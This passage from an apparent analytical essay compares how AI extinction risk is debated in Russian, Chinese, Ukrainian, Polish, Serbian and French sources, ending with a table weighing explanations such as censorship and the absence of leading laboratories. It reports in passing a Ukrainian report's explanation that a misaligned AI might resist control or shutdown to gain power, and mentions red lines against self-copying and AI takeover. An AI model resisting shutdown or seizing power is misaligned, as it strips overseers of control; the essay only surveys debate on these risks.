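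Some Russians also commented that month. Svetlana Prokopyeva wrote a column for Radio Svoboda on the fear of superintelligence, beginning with the ability of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra to find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems. In Russia, Dmitry Medvedev published a Telegram post called "On AI and the end of the world" on 14 September. According to Lenta.ru, he wrote that the fears were real but the prospect of AI destroying humanity was hazy, which is much calmer than the headlines Vesti.ru took from him.

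On the same day German Klimenko, a former adviser to Putin on the internet, told the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva that humanity was much more likely to burn in a nuclear fire than to die because of AI. He did not rule out death by AI, and he recalled that some people who developed the atomic bomb had gone mad and said that nobody should do such work. His answer is what one would expect if fear of nuclear war crowds out fear of AI, though the topic was evidently still being discussed on Moscow radio.

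Three comments are too few to show whether the debate is livelier inside Russia or in exile, and officials and former officials can say things that might be risky for a liberal critic. Still, exile journalists were not obviously ahead of people in Russia in discussing a subject that was in the news everywhere.

T-Invariant, whose editors include émigré science journalists, has published on both sides. In *Where is artificial intelligence taking us?* (2023), it recommended an interview with Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist then working on AI safety, to readers who had not yet realised how serious things were. The interviewer, Sergei Nemalevich, worked for Radio Liberty.

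Four months later T-Invariant's *Fear and trembling* took the opposite view. The columnist suspected that AI developers were spreading alarm to attract public money and share the blame if something went wrong. The columnist also wrote that one bomb falling on a peaceful city had done incomparably more damage than all existing AI. That was true, but the signatories of the extinction statement were worried about systems that did not exist yet.

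The columnist made a stronger case against international inspection, arguing that uranium mines and plutonium plants are visible from space, while an AI system at an early stage might not be. Sergei Kuznetsov made nearly the same point on the Russian Defence Ministry's channel three years later. A sceptic abroad and an expert on military television could thus reach the same objection without censorship playing a part.

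The columnist also asked why people had attacked 5G masts during the pandemic but were not demonstrating against AI. The columnist's answer was that the virus had frightened people and masts were something they could break, while those who warned about AI had not offered a single convincing scenario. Turchin and Denkenberger had published several dozen scenarios in English in 2018. These might not have convinced the columnist, but participants in a Russian-language debate would have had to address them.

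ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site that publishes in Russian and English, has published a similar mixture. *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats (2025)* reported on a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said that superintelligence could destroy humanity intentionally or by accident. The following year Vasily Smirnov wrote a rebuttal, *The big, bad AI that isn't*, which argued that chatbots predict text and have no will, and attributed the warnings mainly to greed for money or fame. He also complained that companies that had signed the extinction statement in 2023 had called for slower development and then carried on, though the statement contained no such call.

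Smirnov ended with the reassurance that a digital supermind is no threat to the world as long as there is an "off" button within reach. Dudakov had earlier given TASS much the same advice about pulling the plug. The argument has the same weakness in Russia as it does abroad.

The test has a large gap because nobody has systematically searched the archives of Meduza or Novaya Gazeta Europe. No home-grown argument about extinction is known from either outlet, and The Insider's coverage is equally uncertain. Given how much these outlets publish, any of them may have run a serious piece, and ten such articles would change the result considerably.

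### China, where censorship has not prevented debate

China is the hardest test of the idea that strict censorship is enough to stop debate on the subject. If it is enough, Chinese scientists should be at least as quiet as Russian ones. But China has plenty of laboratories and professors, so if those matter more, its debate should be much livelier than Russia's.

China does have a livelier debate. In March 2024 Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the Chinese signatories of the extinction statement, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, met Bengio, Hinton and other foreign scientists in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Brian Tse, whose advice the Russian effective altruists had followed in 2018, founded Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. In 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed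 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the severe risks of advanced models, including loss of control. No Russian developer is known to have such a framework.

Organisers in China and Russia began with similar advice and, in the Russians' opinion, similar laws on non-profits. China then developed institutions for the subject, but Russia did not. This is good evidence that people in a censored country can discuss the danger when senior scientists take it up and the state tolerates the discussion.

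The comparison with China doesn't show that censorship was harmless in Russia. Chinese scientists have strong laboratories, a vast domestic audience and invitations to the summits that Russia did not attend. They also work largely through approved institutions, which might not protect an independent campaigner who wanted to stop a Chinese company. Censorship could have little effect on a debate led by famous professors but end one that depended on a few volunteers in a semi-basement.

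### Ukraine, where the war has not stopped publication

Ukraine is also at war, and many educated people have left. But Western sanctions do not isolate it, and Ukrainians can work with an American institute without fear of the Russian laws on foreign agents. If censorship or isolation explained why Russians rarely debate whether AI could destroy humanity, Ukrainians should debate it noticeably more. They should debate it about as little as Russians do if the cause were the war or something older.

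Ukrainians do publish on the subject. In October 2025 the Razumkov Centre, a policy institute in Kyiv, released Olha Pyshchulina's *Штучний інтелект – можливості, небезпеки, фактори ризику* ("Artificial intelligence: opportunities, dangers, risk factors"). Pyshchulina explained that a misaligned system might resist being controlled or switched off, especially if resisting and gaining power seemed the most effective way to reach its goals. She concluded that superintelligence must remain under human control.

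Her report is a useful introduction, but much of it relays other people's findings and warnings, and it offers little new argument. She relied on a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a study commissioned by the American government, and explanations by IBM. One of her sources on the singularity was an article on Habr, a Russian-language site for programmers. She wrote that people most often consider the loss of jobs the greatest danger. According to a footnote, ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated parts of the text.

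Journalists in Ukraine relay the warnings too. *AI could destroy humanity* (2026), on the local news site Korabelov.info, covered Coxon's resignation the same day Radio Svoboda did. In November Nadiia Balovsiak wrote a feature for the business publication DSnews on how fear of AI was becoming mainstream as AI companies' own employees gave warnings. The feature appeared in Ukrainian and Russian, so it also belongs to the Russian-language discussion, though most readers in Russia will never see it.

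These texts show that a country can be under daily attack and still publish on AI and extinction. In this small sample, the home-grown debates in Ukraine and Russia look similar, which is weak evidence against censorship and isolation as explanations for how little debate there is in Russia. The comparison can't separate the effect of war from that of the older causes, because Ukraine has no leading AI laboratory either.

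### Poland and what is normal outside English

Comparing Russia with a country that has no war or comparable censorship, such as Poland, can help show what is unusual about Russia. If the war and repression are the main reason Russian authors write so little about AI causing human extinction, Polish authors should be arguing about it much more. But if English and the American laboratories dominate the subject everywhere, a country like Poland may also have only a few authors who write about it.

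Poland has at least one author committed to the subject, Jakub Growiec. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025) is his story about how AI might soon destroy humanity. He introduced it by arguing that nobody understands or controls what happens inside modern neural networks, although their abilities keep improving. He wrote the story in Polish and translated it with the help of GPT-4o, and he remarked on the irony. Five months later he published a second story, *Agent 002* (2025), which opens with a complaint that people can't imagine an intelligence unlike their own.

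Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, used to study long-run growth on the principle that more was better. He now studies both AI's potential to increase growth and the risk of AI takeover and human extinction. In February 2026 he presented *The Economics of Transformative AI*, whose subtitle includes *p(doom)*, to an AI safety seminar.

No one in Russia is known to combine what Growiec does. Turchin has written far more, but outside universities and, in recent years, mostly in English. Belobragina works at a university and starts from Bostrom's work, but she was a postgraduate when she wrote her paper. If one senior economist at a Moscow university had changed subjects as Growiec did, the Russian debate would be noticeably stronger. In a field this small, chance may account for a fair part of the difference between two countries.

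The other examples from Europe are mixed. Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026), of the Ethnographic Institute of the Serbian Academy of Sciences and Arts, studied public perceptions of AI risk in *Од апокалиптичне претње до предмета подсмеха* ("From apocalyptic threat to object of ridicule"). The fear is evidently familiar enough in Serbia for people to joke about it. In France, Victor Storchan's *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (2026) introduced readers of the journal Le Grand Continent to Roman Yampolskiy's view that people are creating something able to replace or even destroy them. French has a large readership and France has a strong AI company, Mistral, yet this warning too came from a scientist based abroad.

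A few authors are too small a sample to describe the debate in Polish, Serbian or French, but they raise the possibility that Russian is less unusual than it seems beside English. Most languages may have only relayed warnings, the occasional academic and one or two persistent writers.

### The explanations compared

The table tests each explanation against the five comparisons. "Fits" means the result is roughly what we would expect if that cause were important, and "against" means the result is not what we would expect. All these judgements are tentative, and the last column gives the main reason for doubt.

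| Explanation | Before and after 2022 | Outlets abroad | China | Ukraine | Poland | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Partly fits | Against | Against | Against | Unclear | The main exile archives are unsearched |
| Emigration | Partly fits | Against | No test | Unclear | No test | Émigré Telegram channels are hard to find |
| Sanctions and isolation | Partly fits | Against | No test | Against | Unclear | Few Ukrainian texts |
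| Wartime priorities | Partly fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Older causes predict the same results |
| Specialists read English | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits | Against | No data on what Russian specialists read |
| No leading laboratory | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against | English-language warnings predate the laboratories |
| Little money, few organisers | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Evidence comes mainly from two groups of organisers |
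| Start outside universities | Fits | No test | Fits | No test | Fits | Depends on a few prominent professors |

The older explanations do better on this comparison partly because it is an easier test for them. If the missing laboratory is the cause, there should be little debate in Russia in any year, and that has been the case. Blaming the invasion requires showing that the debate changed at a particular time, which is harder. The entries under "before and after 2022" therefore shouldn't count equally.

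The comparisons with China and Poland are also weak grounds for rejecting an explanation. China differs from Russia in so many ways that almost any of them could account for its livelier debate. The two "against" entries for Poland would change to "fits" without Growiec, who wrote in Polish first and without a laboratory's backing.

A better test would be to count the people who have argued about extinction in their own names in Russian, Ukrainian, Polish, French and Chinese, using the same search terms and years, and then adjust for the number of speakers of each language. If the Russian figure were close to the Polish and French ones, there would be less to explain about Russian in particular, and the more interesting question would be why English and Chinese are different.
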